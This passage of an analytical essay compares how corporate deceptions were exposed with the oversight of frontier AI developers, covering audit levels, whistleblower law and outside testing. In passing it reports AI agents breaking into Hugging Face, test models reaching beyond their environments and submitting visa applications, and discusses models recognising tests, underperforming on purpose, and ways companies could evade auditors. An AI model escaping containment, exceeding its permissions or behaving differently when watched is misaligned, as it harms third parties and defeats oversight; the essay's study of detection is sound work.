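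At about this time, California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, reportedly opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Three dismissals

In the same week as the alerts, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, that the three had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. The researchers said little at first, then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups on 8 October.

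Their accounts differ from the company's and from one another. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation, wrote that the company had dismissed him over the way he communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him more details. Balesni had been working on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable to human monitors. He said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety groups. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which a technical error had made available to her, and had reported it within minutes.

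In the letter, the three denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. The three also feared that the dismissals would discourage colleagues from speaking openly about safety.

OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and had followed a thorough investigation (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)). The company did not say what information the researchers had mishandled.

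Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and that its stated reason was their handling of information. The public does not know what the information was, or whether it concerned any undisclosed incident. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of it related to the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. This fits either account, because a company has good reason to protect a description of its own network, especially after a break-in, but an outside investigator may need the same description to understand how the agents got out.

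Hyundai also accused Kim Gwang-ho of leaking secrets, but he had given his documents to a regulator, which could check them. Nobody has claimed that the OpenAI researchers went to a regulator, and existing law would probably not protect disclosures to a private group. Their case is closer to an ordinary employment dispute, except that one of those dismissed had been helping outsiders investigate the company. Even if OpenAI had good grounds in all three cases, the next employee it assigns to help an evaluator will probably be more careful about what they say.

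### Delve's identical audit reports

Delve, an American start-up, sells software that is supposed to use AI to get companies through security audits quickly. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm states whether a software seller's security measures are sound. The law does not require the report, but many business customers will not buy software without one, so a young company may find it hard to sell, much as Arconic found with its British certificate.

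In December 2025 a few hundred of Delve's clients received an email from an unknown sender, saying that Delve had left their confidential audit reports in a spreadsheet anyone could open and that the reports were fraudulent. An employee of one client compared notes with people at several others, and in March 2026 published an analysis in *Delve* under the pseudonym deepdelver (2026). The analysis covered 494 leaked reports and found that nearly all had identical wording. Deepdelver concluded that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and findings, and that the audit firms signed them without checking.

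Identical wording is weaker evidence than the identical mouse data the FDA found. Audit firms use standard text, and the author says two firms handled more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months, so much of the text would have matched anyway. Identical findings about companies with different systems would be harder to explain.

More tellingly, the author reports from first-hand experience that Delve's software gave clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, which they could accept with a click. The software also produced a web page advertising a client's security before the client had done any work, and the page for the author's company listed data recovery tests that the company never carried out.

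The author admits that the company adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. Delve's clients therefore share some of the blame. Some of them passed misleading documents on to their own customers, and may now have a reason to put all of it on Delve.

Delve denied the accusations to its clients and, according to the author, blamed jealous competitors. In public it called the analysis misleading and said that it supplied software and templates, while independent auditors issued the reports. That would be a good defence if the auditors did their own work, but that is disputed. The author's anonymity makes it hard to rule out a competitor's involvement, but the leaked reports are online, so anyone can check the wording.

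Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with it in April 2026, and Delve offered its customers new audits. No court or accounting regulator seems to have ruled publicly on whether the original reports were fraudulent.

### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick and announced that it had a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard, which put it in second place. Visitors to LMArena ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into a rating similar to a chess player's.

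The version ranked second on the leaderboard differed from the one people could download. Researchers who tried both soon noticed that the leaderboard version wrote much longer answers and used a lot of emojis. Meta had disclosed the difference, but not prominently. It called the ranked model an "experimental chat version" in its announcement and said in small print under a chart that it had optimised the model for conversation.

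Within days, LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer and had not interpreted the rules as LMArena expected. It published more than 2,000 of the votes, with the models' answers, so that people could judge for themselves. It then tested the downloadable version, which ranked about 32nd.

Meta answered that it experimented with all kinds of customised versions. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, also denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on questions from standard tests. He said the uneven quality users reported was due to early problems in the services running the model.

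*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. Picking the highest-scoring version can raise a score even if no version is better than the others. If 27 equally good models have ratings that differ only by chance, the highest rating will on average be about two standard deviations too high. LMArena disputed parts of the paper and said that any developer could test versions privately.

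In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different tests. LeCun was starting his own company and had fallen out with Meta over its direction, so he was not a neutral witness, but his account matches outsiders' measurements.

The ranked model was a special test sample, like the cars with altered doors that Daihatsu used in crash tests. However, Meta had mentioned the difference in print, and LMArena, like UL with its phone benchmark, could not keep the product off the market.

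### How each case came to light

| Case | Who noticed first, outside the company | Detection route |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face's security staff | Injury, since the victim found the damage |
| German wiki | Probably the site's moderator, then researchers | Measurement, in the form of a search through public records, followed by journalists with inside sources |
| US government websites | Nobody, as far as is known | OpenAI's own review, after outsiders had found other sites |
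| Dismissals at OpenAI | The Wall Street Journal | Journalist, then the researchers themselves |
| Delve | The unknown sender of an email | A leak, which may or may not have come from an insider, then customers |
| Llama 4 | Researchers who tried both versions | Measurement, with later support from an insider |

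## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares thirteen of the best-documented deceptions. It leaves out incidents at AI companies, because nobody has shown that those companies deceived a certifier. "Years undetected" is the time from the earliest known deception until it was proved, so several figures are rough.

| Case | Form of deception | First suspicion | Proof | Official action | Years undetected | What the certifier did |
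|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Defeat device | 2013, university engineers | August 2015, California regulators | 2015, approval refused | About 7 | Repeated the test that the software recognised, then retested differently |
| PIP | Unapproved gel | 2007, surgeons | March 2010, French inspectors | March 2010, implants suspended | More than 7 | TÜV audited the factory and found nothing |
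| Theranos | Machines reportedly kept from inspectors | 2013, employees | 2014, employees, or January 2016, inspectors | 2016, certificate revoked | Up to 2 | Missed the machines in 2013 and returned in 2015 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Withheld facts about flight software | Late 2018, after a crash | 2019, internal messages | March 2019, grounding | 2 to 3 | Delegated much of the approval work |
| GM ignition switch | Withheld defect | 2007, a state trooper | 2013 and 2014, an engineer, then GM's files | February 2014, recall | About 2 | The safety agency declined to investigate in 2007 |
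| Arconic cladding | Withheld fire tests | 2017, after the Grenfell fire | Company emails | Police and public inquiry | More than 10 | Kept the certificate in force without the data |
| Bolar | Another company's drug in the test | June 1989, a contractor's scientist | June 1989, admission to the contractor | June 1989, samples collected | About 2 | Collected samples that Bolar had switched |
| Mitsubishi | False running resistance | By 2016, Nissan | April 2016, Mitsubishi's own inquiry | August 2016, order to stop sales | 25 | Accepted the maker's figures |
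| Ranbaxy | Invented test data | 2004, WHO inspectors | 2004, an internal team | 2006, new applications frozen | About 4 | Went on approving drugs after the first report |
| Hyundai and Kia | Understated engine defect | 2015, an engineer | August 2016, the engineer's documents | May 2017, investigations | About 1 | Opened its investigations nine months after getting the documents |
| Daihatsu | Altered test cars, false records | April 2023, an informant | April 2023, Daihatsu's admission | January 2024, correction order | 34 | Sent examiners to some tests and noticed nothing |
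| GVK | Copied heart traces | 2012, a former employee | May 2014, French inspectors | July 2015, medicines suspended | Several | Followed up a tip in 2012 and found the copies in 2014 |
| Synapse | Apparently manipulated blood results | 2020, Spanish inspectors | 2020 to 2022, the same inspectors | May 2024, medicines suspended | About 7 | Found it, after other agencies had inspected and missed it |

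Certifiers or regulators were the first to suspect something in only two of the thirteen cases, Ranbaxy and Synapse. But they supplied the proof in five: Volkswagen, PIP, Theranos, GVK and Synapse.

In four of those five, someone without legal powers noticed a problem, and an authority proved deception two or three years later. Proving it usually means getting into a factory, demanding raw records or refusing an approval, which a surgeon or a university engineer can't do. The delay is harder to excuse, because in the Volkswagen and PIP cases the authorities spent much of it asking the company to explain itself.

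Most of these thirteen cases are famous, and courts or inquiries documented them unusually well, so they aren't a random sample. Finding out how often each kind of person exposes a deception would require collecting every case that meets a fixed definition.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Economists have done this for a related kind of fraud, in which large companies mislead their shareholders. In 2010 Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published the final version of the study that NBER had summarised in 2007. They began with 2,171 American lawsuits in which shareholders jointly accused a company of misleading them between 1996 and 2004. They kept only US companies with more than $750 million in assets, and dropped suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom.

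The researchers read about 800 news articles on each case to identify who had brought the alleged fraud to light, which was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. They classified every case twice, a year apart. The companies settled before any verdict, so the frauds are only alleged, and some may have been gross negligence.

In 64 cases the company's own management or board revealed the problem. The table covers the other 152.

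| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 10 | 6.6% |
| Clients and competitors | 7 | 4.6% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% |
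| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% |

The figure for short sellers is the least certain. It includes only five cases identified directly. The other 17 were added because bets against the company had risen sharply in the three months before the news. As in the later version, no group dominates in the 2007 NBER draft, which covered 230 cases. Short sellers and shareholders together accounted for only 9% of them, employees for 19%, industry regulators for 16% and auditors for 14%.

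Auditors, the Securities and Exchange Commission and industry regulators, whose job includes catching misconduct, revealed the fraud in 30% of the 152 cases. Their share was 23% for frauds that ended before July 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to tighten corporate accounting, and 53% for those that ended after it. The share revealed by auditors alone rose from 6% to 24%. The later period has only 38 cases, and other things changed too, including the standard that sets out auditors' responsibility for finding fraud. Still, it seems that auditors can find more fraud when the rules require more of them.

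Private certifiers have little commercial reason to expose a client's deception. Half of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client soon afterwards, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client was exposed by some other outsider. A medical device maker can also change its notified body, so a private certifier has a similar reason to be careful about accusing a client.

Rewards seem to make employees more likely to reveal fraud. In health care, where the False Claims Act often offers such rewards, employees revealed 7 of 17 frauds (41%), compared with 19 of 135 (14%) in other industries. Seven cases is not many, but the gap remained after accounting for regulation and the typical number of management layers in each industry. Rewards did not appear to bring many weak claims, since a smaller share of suits failed or settled cheaply in health care than in other industries.

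Employees also played the main role in exposing fraud in a much larger recent survey. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from an association of professional fraud investigators, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employer. Tips exposed 43% of them, and more than half the tips came from employees. Internal auditors found 15% and external auditors about 2%. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents American auditing firms, argues that a fraud often reaches the external auditor only after earlier checks have failed. That is a fair point about theft, where the company is the victim and wants its staff to find the thief, but when the company itself is deceiving a certifier, its internal checks may be part of the deception.

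### Why accounts are an imperfect guide to products

Short sellers and analysts revealed more than a quarter of the accounting cases. They compare a company's published figures with its rivals', but product test results are mostly confidential. Traders can short a listed carmaker's shares, but a rigged crash test doesn't show up in its quarterly accounts. PIP and Theranos had no publicly traded shares to short.

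Product fraud can be discovered in ways that accounting fraud can't. Outsiders can rent a product and test it themselves, as the West Virginia engineers did with the Passat they drove to Seattle. A product can also injure people, and a doctor might report the injuries.

Several deceptions in the first table lasted seven years or more. The frauds in the 2007 draft had typically run for 15 months if auditors exposed them and 21 months if employees did. One likely reason for the difference is that a company with false accounts has to publish new figures every three months and eventually runs short of cash, while a company with a false crash-test report doesn't have to keep updating it.

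The two kinds overlap, since in about a third of the shareholder cases the company had hidden some other legal violation, such as price fixing. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that employees matter and that no single monitor catches most fraud, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to cars or implants.

### The frauds that nobody exposed

These shares cover only exposed frauds. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to try to estimate how many stay hidden. About a fifth of large American companies used Andersen. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, they had to find new auditors, and investors and reporters examined them with unusual suspicion.

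The authors looked only at frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the new scrutiny could not have deterred them. They assumed that fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies. If so, any extra frauds that emerged at the former clients show what ordinary scrutiny had missed:

detection rate in normal times ≤ share of other companies exposed ÷ share of former Andersen clients exposed

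If 1% of other companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients were caught committing fraud (invented figures), ordinary scrutiny would be catching at most a third of fraud, because even the intense scrutiny of Andersen's former clients probably missed some. The paper's actual best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. This implies that about one in ten large listed American companies commits securities fraud in a given year.

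The true detection rate would be higher if Andersen was a worse auditor or attracted worse clients, because more fraud would then have emerged among its clients in any case. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier studies that found no such difference between Andersen and other auditors. Their result also depends on the definition of fraud, ranging from 29% for frauds that auditors revealed to 52% for cases that led to enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission. No comparable estimate exists for product fraud, though Japan's record checks after the Daihatsu scandal suggest that a good deal of it also stays hidden.

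A list of exposed cases is easy to misread because it omits the hidden ones. Suppose that of 100 deceptions, auditors catch 8, other people catch 32, and 60 stay hidden. Auditors then account for 20% of the 40 exposed cases but detect only 8% of all deceptions. If a new reward program leads employees to report 30 of the hidden cases, the auditors' share falls to 8 out of 70, or 11%, although they are working as well as before.

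Some deceptions may also be more likely than others to stay hidden. Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou (2024), in *Fraud Power Laws*, found that surprisingly many detected accounting frauds are extremely large. They suggest that a manager who gets away with a small fraud concludes that the monitor is weak and tries a larger one. If that is right, the famous cases come disproportionately from places where monitoring had already failed several times, since a certifier that caught the same people at their first attempt would have prevented the scandal.

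### Cheating that audits prevented

The same invented example can include companies that never cheated. Suppose 150 companies would have cheated without audits. The prospect of an audit deterred 40, and auditors made another 10 correct a false figure before approval. The remaining 100 are the deceptions in the example. Auditors have then prevented, corrected or exposed 58 out of 150, or 39%, but they are still credited with only 8 of the 40 cases in the public record.

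The true extent of deception is unknown, but one experiment shows that audits can deter it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial at 473 plants, run with the state regulator. Half the plants kept the usual system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent independent engineers to repeat a random fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

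Under the usual system, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the limit. Auditors often charged less than the measurements would have cost, so some had presumably not taken them. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%. The plants also polluted less, and the dirtiest ones improved most.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't tell which one mattered most. It is also easier to remeasure pollution than to check, say, whether a company was honest about an old fire test. But the experiment is closer to product certification than the accounting studies are, because the plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, as PIP did. It suggests that an audit's deterrent effect depends heavily on who hires the auditor and whether anyone checks the auditor's work. The invented example's figure of 40 deterred companies may therefore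 be far too high for a weak system.

Regulators' successes can also go almost unnoticed. Seife (2015), in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, identified 57 published clinical trials in which FDA inspectors had found serious violations, including false information in 22. Only three of the 78 journal articles from those trials mentioned the problems. The FDA documents referred to about 600 trials, but Seife could identify few of them because the agency had blacked out most of the names. Anyone counting scandals from newspapers or journals would have missed nearly all of these discoveries.

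The most direct way to measure detection is to submit fakes and count how many get through. GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, did this to Energy Star, the government's label for efficient appliances (*Energy Star Program*, 2010). It invented four companies and 20 products. The programme certified 15 of the products, including a petrol-powered alarm clock, rejected two and did not reply about three. GAO called Energy Star largely a self-certification programme, so this result is weak evidence about notified bodies or the FAA. But it is the only figure here for which the investigators knew exactly how many deceptions there were to find.

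### Why some deceptions lasted for decades

Three differences between the products and companies explain much of the variation in the first table. One is whether outsiders can buy the product and measure the property in question. They could do this with Volkswagen's cars, GM's switches and the phones programmed to cheat in speed tests, but not easily with the MAX's flight software. Checking the blood levels a generic drug produces requires a new trial on volunteers.

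But being able to measure a product helps little if nobody has a reason to do it. Mitsubishi's false figures lasted 25 years even though anyone could buy its cars. Nissan and the West Virginia engineers both ran their tests for reasons other than catching a cheat.

The cases also differ in how many insiders knew. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting the deception in a given year (again an invented figure), the chance that at least one of n people does is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 5% a year for five people and 63% for 100. Daihatsu's cheating stayed mostly inside one department that few others understood, and it lasted 34 years. At Theranos, staff who ran the tests every day could see the failures, and several left within a few months.

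This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues with the same boss and the same fears don't. Dozens of Volkswagen and Audi employees knew enough to delete documents in 2015, yet no one seems to have told a regulator until that August. Their caution is understandable, since 82% of employees who exposed an accounting fraud under their own names said they had been dismissed, pushed out or given work with much less responsibility.

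Harm exposes a deception only if people can see the harm and trace it to the product. An air crash meets both conditions. PIP's ruptured implants and the Cobalt's failed airbags met only the first, because other makers' implants and airbags sometimes fail too. The extra pollution from Volkswagen's diesels may well shorten lives, but no doctor could trace an illness to a particular car.

Before 2017, all three factors made the problem with Arconic's panels hard to discover. A builder could buy a panel but would have needed a specialist laboratory to test it, only a few people knew of the failed tests, and the danger was not visible until a building burned. Synapse's blood results were no easier for an outsider to question. Patients were unlikely to notice a small difference between two tablets, and no informant is known to have come forward. The Spanish inspectors found the overlapping curves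 because they had the individual results from Synapse, whereas the British Board of Agrément never obtained individual results from Arconic.

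## Detection channels for the oversight of AI developers

Anyone checking a frontier AI developer, a company building the most capable general-purpose AI models, starts in a position closer to the British Board of Agrément's than to the Spanish drug inspectors'. The company holds nearly all the test results and decides who may see them. In the United States, it also needs nobody's approval to release a model. Most of the routes that exposed Volkswagen, PIP and Ranbaxy exist for AI, but usually in a weaker form.

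### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, based on how much auditors can establish without trusting the company. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain from more auditing. But the paper is frank about what the lower levels would miss, and describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

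| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor gets | What it can find | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Most of what the company says |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Partial access to the models' internals, samples of logs, records of computing use, staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results, policies that staff ignore | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving it |
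| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks |

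An AAL-1 auditor uses the model much as a customer would, but with fewer restrictions. The auditor can ask for help with a cyberattack, read the model's reasoning, and switch off the filters that would normally block the answer. After three weeks, the auditor might report no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of attack. That finding would not cover a second model that the company uses internally and never mentioned. The Theranos inspectors had the same problem in 2013, when they saw the commercial machines but not the Edisons.

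An AAL-2 audit would catch a company that ran ten tests and published the best three, because the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and asks staff in several departments how they really make decisions. But the company still supplies the logs that the auditor samples. PIP deleted its industrial gel purchases from its records, and an AI company could similarly leave a training run out of its logs.

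At AAL-3, the auditor would look for such gaps by comparing the company's available computing power with the uses it has declared, much like comparing PIP's gel purchases with its finished implants. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If its declared training, tests and customer services add up to 60 million, the auditor can ask what the other 12 million were for. Idle or broken chips may explain some of the gap. The method fails if the company has tampered with the meters or rented chips that the auditor doesn't know about.

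Only AAL-4 is supposed to rule out material deception, because at each lower level the company could falsify something that the auditor doesn't check independently. Brundage and colleagues write that a very sceptical outsider wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. For AAL-4 they borrow from arms control, where each side assumes that the other will cheat if it can. Inspectors would destroy some of the chips to check for tampering.

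Nobody can do this yet. The paper describes AAL-3 as currently at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible, though they could become feasible in early and late 2027, respectively, if large investments began soon. Auditors still lack a dependable way to account for all of a company's computing and a secure way to examine the most valuable models. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tested software for examining models securely, but only on small systems outside commercial use.

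For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. By their own account, then, the audits they recommend today are unlikely to detect deliberate fraud.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator would also check this, and a committee of independent directors would oversee the findings.

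The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the 31st, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so an auditor who starts promptly may at first have little to check those controls against.

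Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls, agree to a narrow scope, and then issue a favourable report on its own work. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the criticism still holds. A company could apparently keep its promise with an AAL-1 audit or something weaker. The companies also choose their auditors, as PIP chose TÜV, whereas AAL-3 would require somebody else to pay.

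California began to fill this gap in September 2026, when it passed laws creating a certification system for independent AI evaluators and a register of AI auditors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That month Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators "embedded" access to its systems, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company for months might get close to AAL-2, depending on what they are allowed to read and publish.

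The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests some models. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reports that these tests depend on voluntary agreements, and that the centre describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government rather than as an independent evaluator. One proposal would make the tests mandatory before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the centre couldn't block a model, and that the developer could release it if the testers missed a deadline. Volkswagen confessed only after California had refused to approve its next cars, so a tester that can't withhold approval might wait a long time for an honest answer.

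The White House has also declined to publish its framework for evaluating AI models after going through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Secrecy can make a test harder to cheat, as with the EPA's extra driving cycles in 2015, but not if the companies can read the framework.

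### Protection for employees

Employees are likely to know about a hidden model or a misleading safety report long before an auditor does. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI staff raised security concerns that executives dismissed, according to a New York Times report that both Duball and Lau et al. cite.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law to protect whistleblowers specifically at frontier AI companies. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company. But it protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments. The law may therefore not protect a contractor, or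 an engineer who maintains the chips and notices an undeclared training run.

To qualify for protection, a safety report must also concern a risk that could lead to more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). But the law separately protects reports that a company has violated SB 53 itself, which among other things forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. This second protection may be more useful to an employee who knows of a deception.

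New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, deals mainly with safety plans and incident reports. Employees in New York can rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which, unlike most states' laws, can protect someone who reports a danger that isn't illegal.

The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, but only if they report a breach of the law. The directive would also be of doubtful help to a researcher whom an American company dismisses in San Francisco.

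The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further than SB 53. It would protect an employee who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding a similar text to the annual defence bill that would also protect contractors. Both versions would stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration, where the public would not hear of them.

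Legal protection doesn't remove every reason to keep quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, risking the loss of nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An employee can also misjudge whom it is safe to tell. SB 53 covers disclosures to public authorities and people inside the company, but not to private evaluators, so employees who have read about the dismissals at OpenAI may hesitate to tell an evaluator what they know.

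None of these laws offers informants a share of the penalties. Brundage and colleagues suggest bounties for employees who reveal undeclared computing power, but only as part of the most demanding audits, and they don't say who would pay. The closest existing reward comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can pay informants when a company has misled investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, so an employee with evidence that its prospectus hid a serious safety problem might have a claim. Someone with equally good evidence that a company had misled only a safety evaluator might not. Kim Gwang-ho's case suggests that this difference could affect who comes forward.

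### Testing from outside

Anyone with an account can measure how often a public model gives dangerous advice, look for ways round its filters, and compare its scores with those the company published, much as researchers did with Llama 4. Outsiders can't test models that the company uses only internally, and they can't see a public model's training data or what it would do without its filters. A refusal might come from the model itself or from a filter, and the difference matters if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter.

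The public may also get a different model from the one the auditor tested. A company can change a filter, an instruction or the rules for routing questions between models without announcing a new version. Brundage and colleagues therefore want AAL-2 auditors to develop statistical signatures of models. Suppose an auditor asks each version the same yes-or-no question 1,000 times, and the audited version answers "yes" 60% of the time and the public version 50%. If the versions were the same, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four percentage points, so a ten-point gap is strong evidence that they differ.

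This method works without the company's cooperation once the auditor has the first set of answers, but it can't tell a deliberate switch from a harmless update. It also compares only the answers to the questions the auditor chose, so a company could change how the model behaves in long tasks while leaving its short answers almost the same.

An AI model may also recognise a test without anyone having intended it. Models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI tests, and an invented scenario can look artificial. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Volkswagen's engineers wrote code to recognise the emissions test, and prosecutors found emails about it. An AI company may have no such code or emails, and may be as mistaken as the auditor about how its model behaves. The company is being deceptive only if it knows about the behaviour and hides it.

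Testing ordinary use, as the West Virginia engineers did, is harder with AI models. Records of real use are private, and an outsider who imitates a real user has to do so convincingly. An AAL-2 auditor would have a better chance, because it could look inside the model for signs of deliberate underperformance.

Outside testers also face a legal risk that the West Virginia engineers didn't face when they rented a Passat. AI companies' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, and a company can close a tester's account. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to use the main federal hacking law to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and trying to get harmful advice out of a chatbot may not count as security research.

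Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbours for good-faith researchers and auditors who follow established practice. The condition is sensible, because without it anyone caught misusing a model could claim to have been testing it. But someone has to decide what counts as established practice, and a company shouldn't be able to use that decision to exclude its critics.

### Regulators and courts

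The European Commission has the strongest powers of any regulator here. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The AI Act also lets it fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its questions. The Commission doesn't approve models before release, so it can't withhold a certificate, but the threat of losing the European market could have a similar effect.

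It is less clear whether these powers cover the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed, in which models under test reached beyond their test environments, as Mascellino reported. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. If that exemption applies, the Commission could examine the models on sale but might have no power over the internal experiments in which the incidents began.

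American duties to report incidents are narrower. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But it defines such incidents mostly by death, injury or catastrophic risk. An agent that quietly takes over a little-used website would probably not qualify, and not reporting it would not count as deception.

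The federal government has made demands of AI companies but hasn't turned them into rules. In October, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the White House's AI task force told companies to report and fix "rogue behavior" (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" and planned a reporting system, but its first official meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies that ignore the warning risk the administration's anger, which may deter them, though that depends on who is in office.

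Even a firm legal duty to report incidents works only if the company notices an incident and admits it. GM had five working days to report a known defect and took about 20 months. Investigators who don't want to rely on the company's account need its records, which may not survive. Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents in 2015. An AI company can also lose evidence without trying to hide anything, because agents produce huge logs that are expensive to store and may contain customers' private data.

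SB 53 makes companies keep the unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, and an American company must generally preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit. Neither rule guarantees that a company will keep the logs of a test that seemed unimportant at the time. Requiring companies to store the logs of all safety tests for a fixed period, in a form that reveals later changes, would be a modest reform compared with AAL-4 and would also help with honest mistakes.

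Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents even if regulators take no interest. In September 2026 OpenAI was already facing a class action that accused it of violating California's computer fraud law over the Hugging Face break-in. If the case goes forward, the plaintiffs' lawyers may get to read what staff wrote at the time. But it could also end in a confidential settlement, as the Melton family's second case against GM did.

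### What rivals could see

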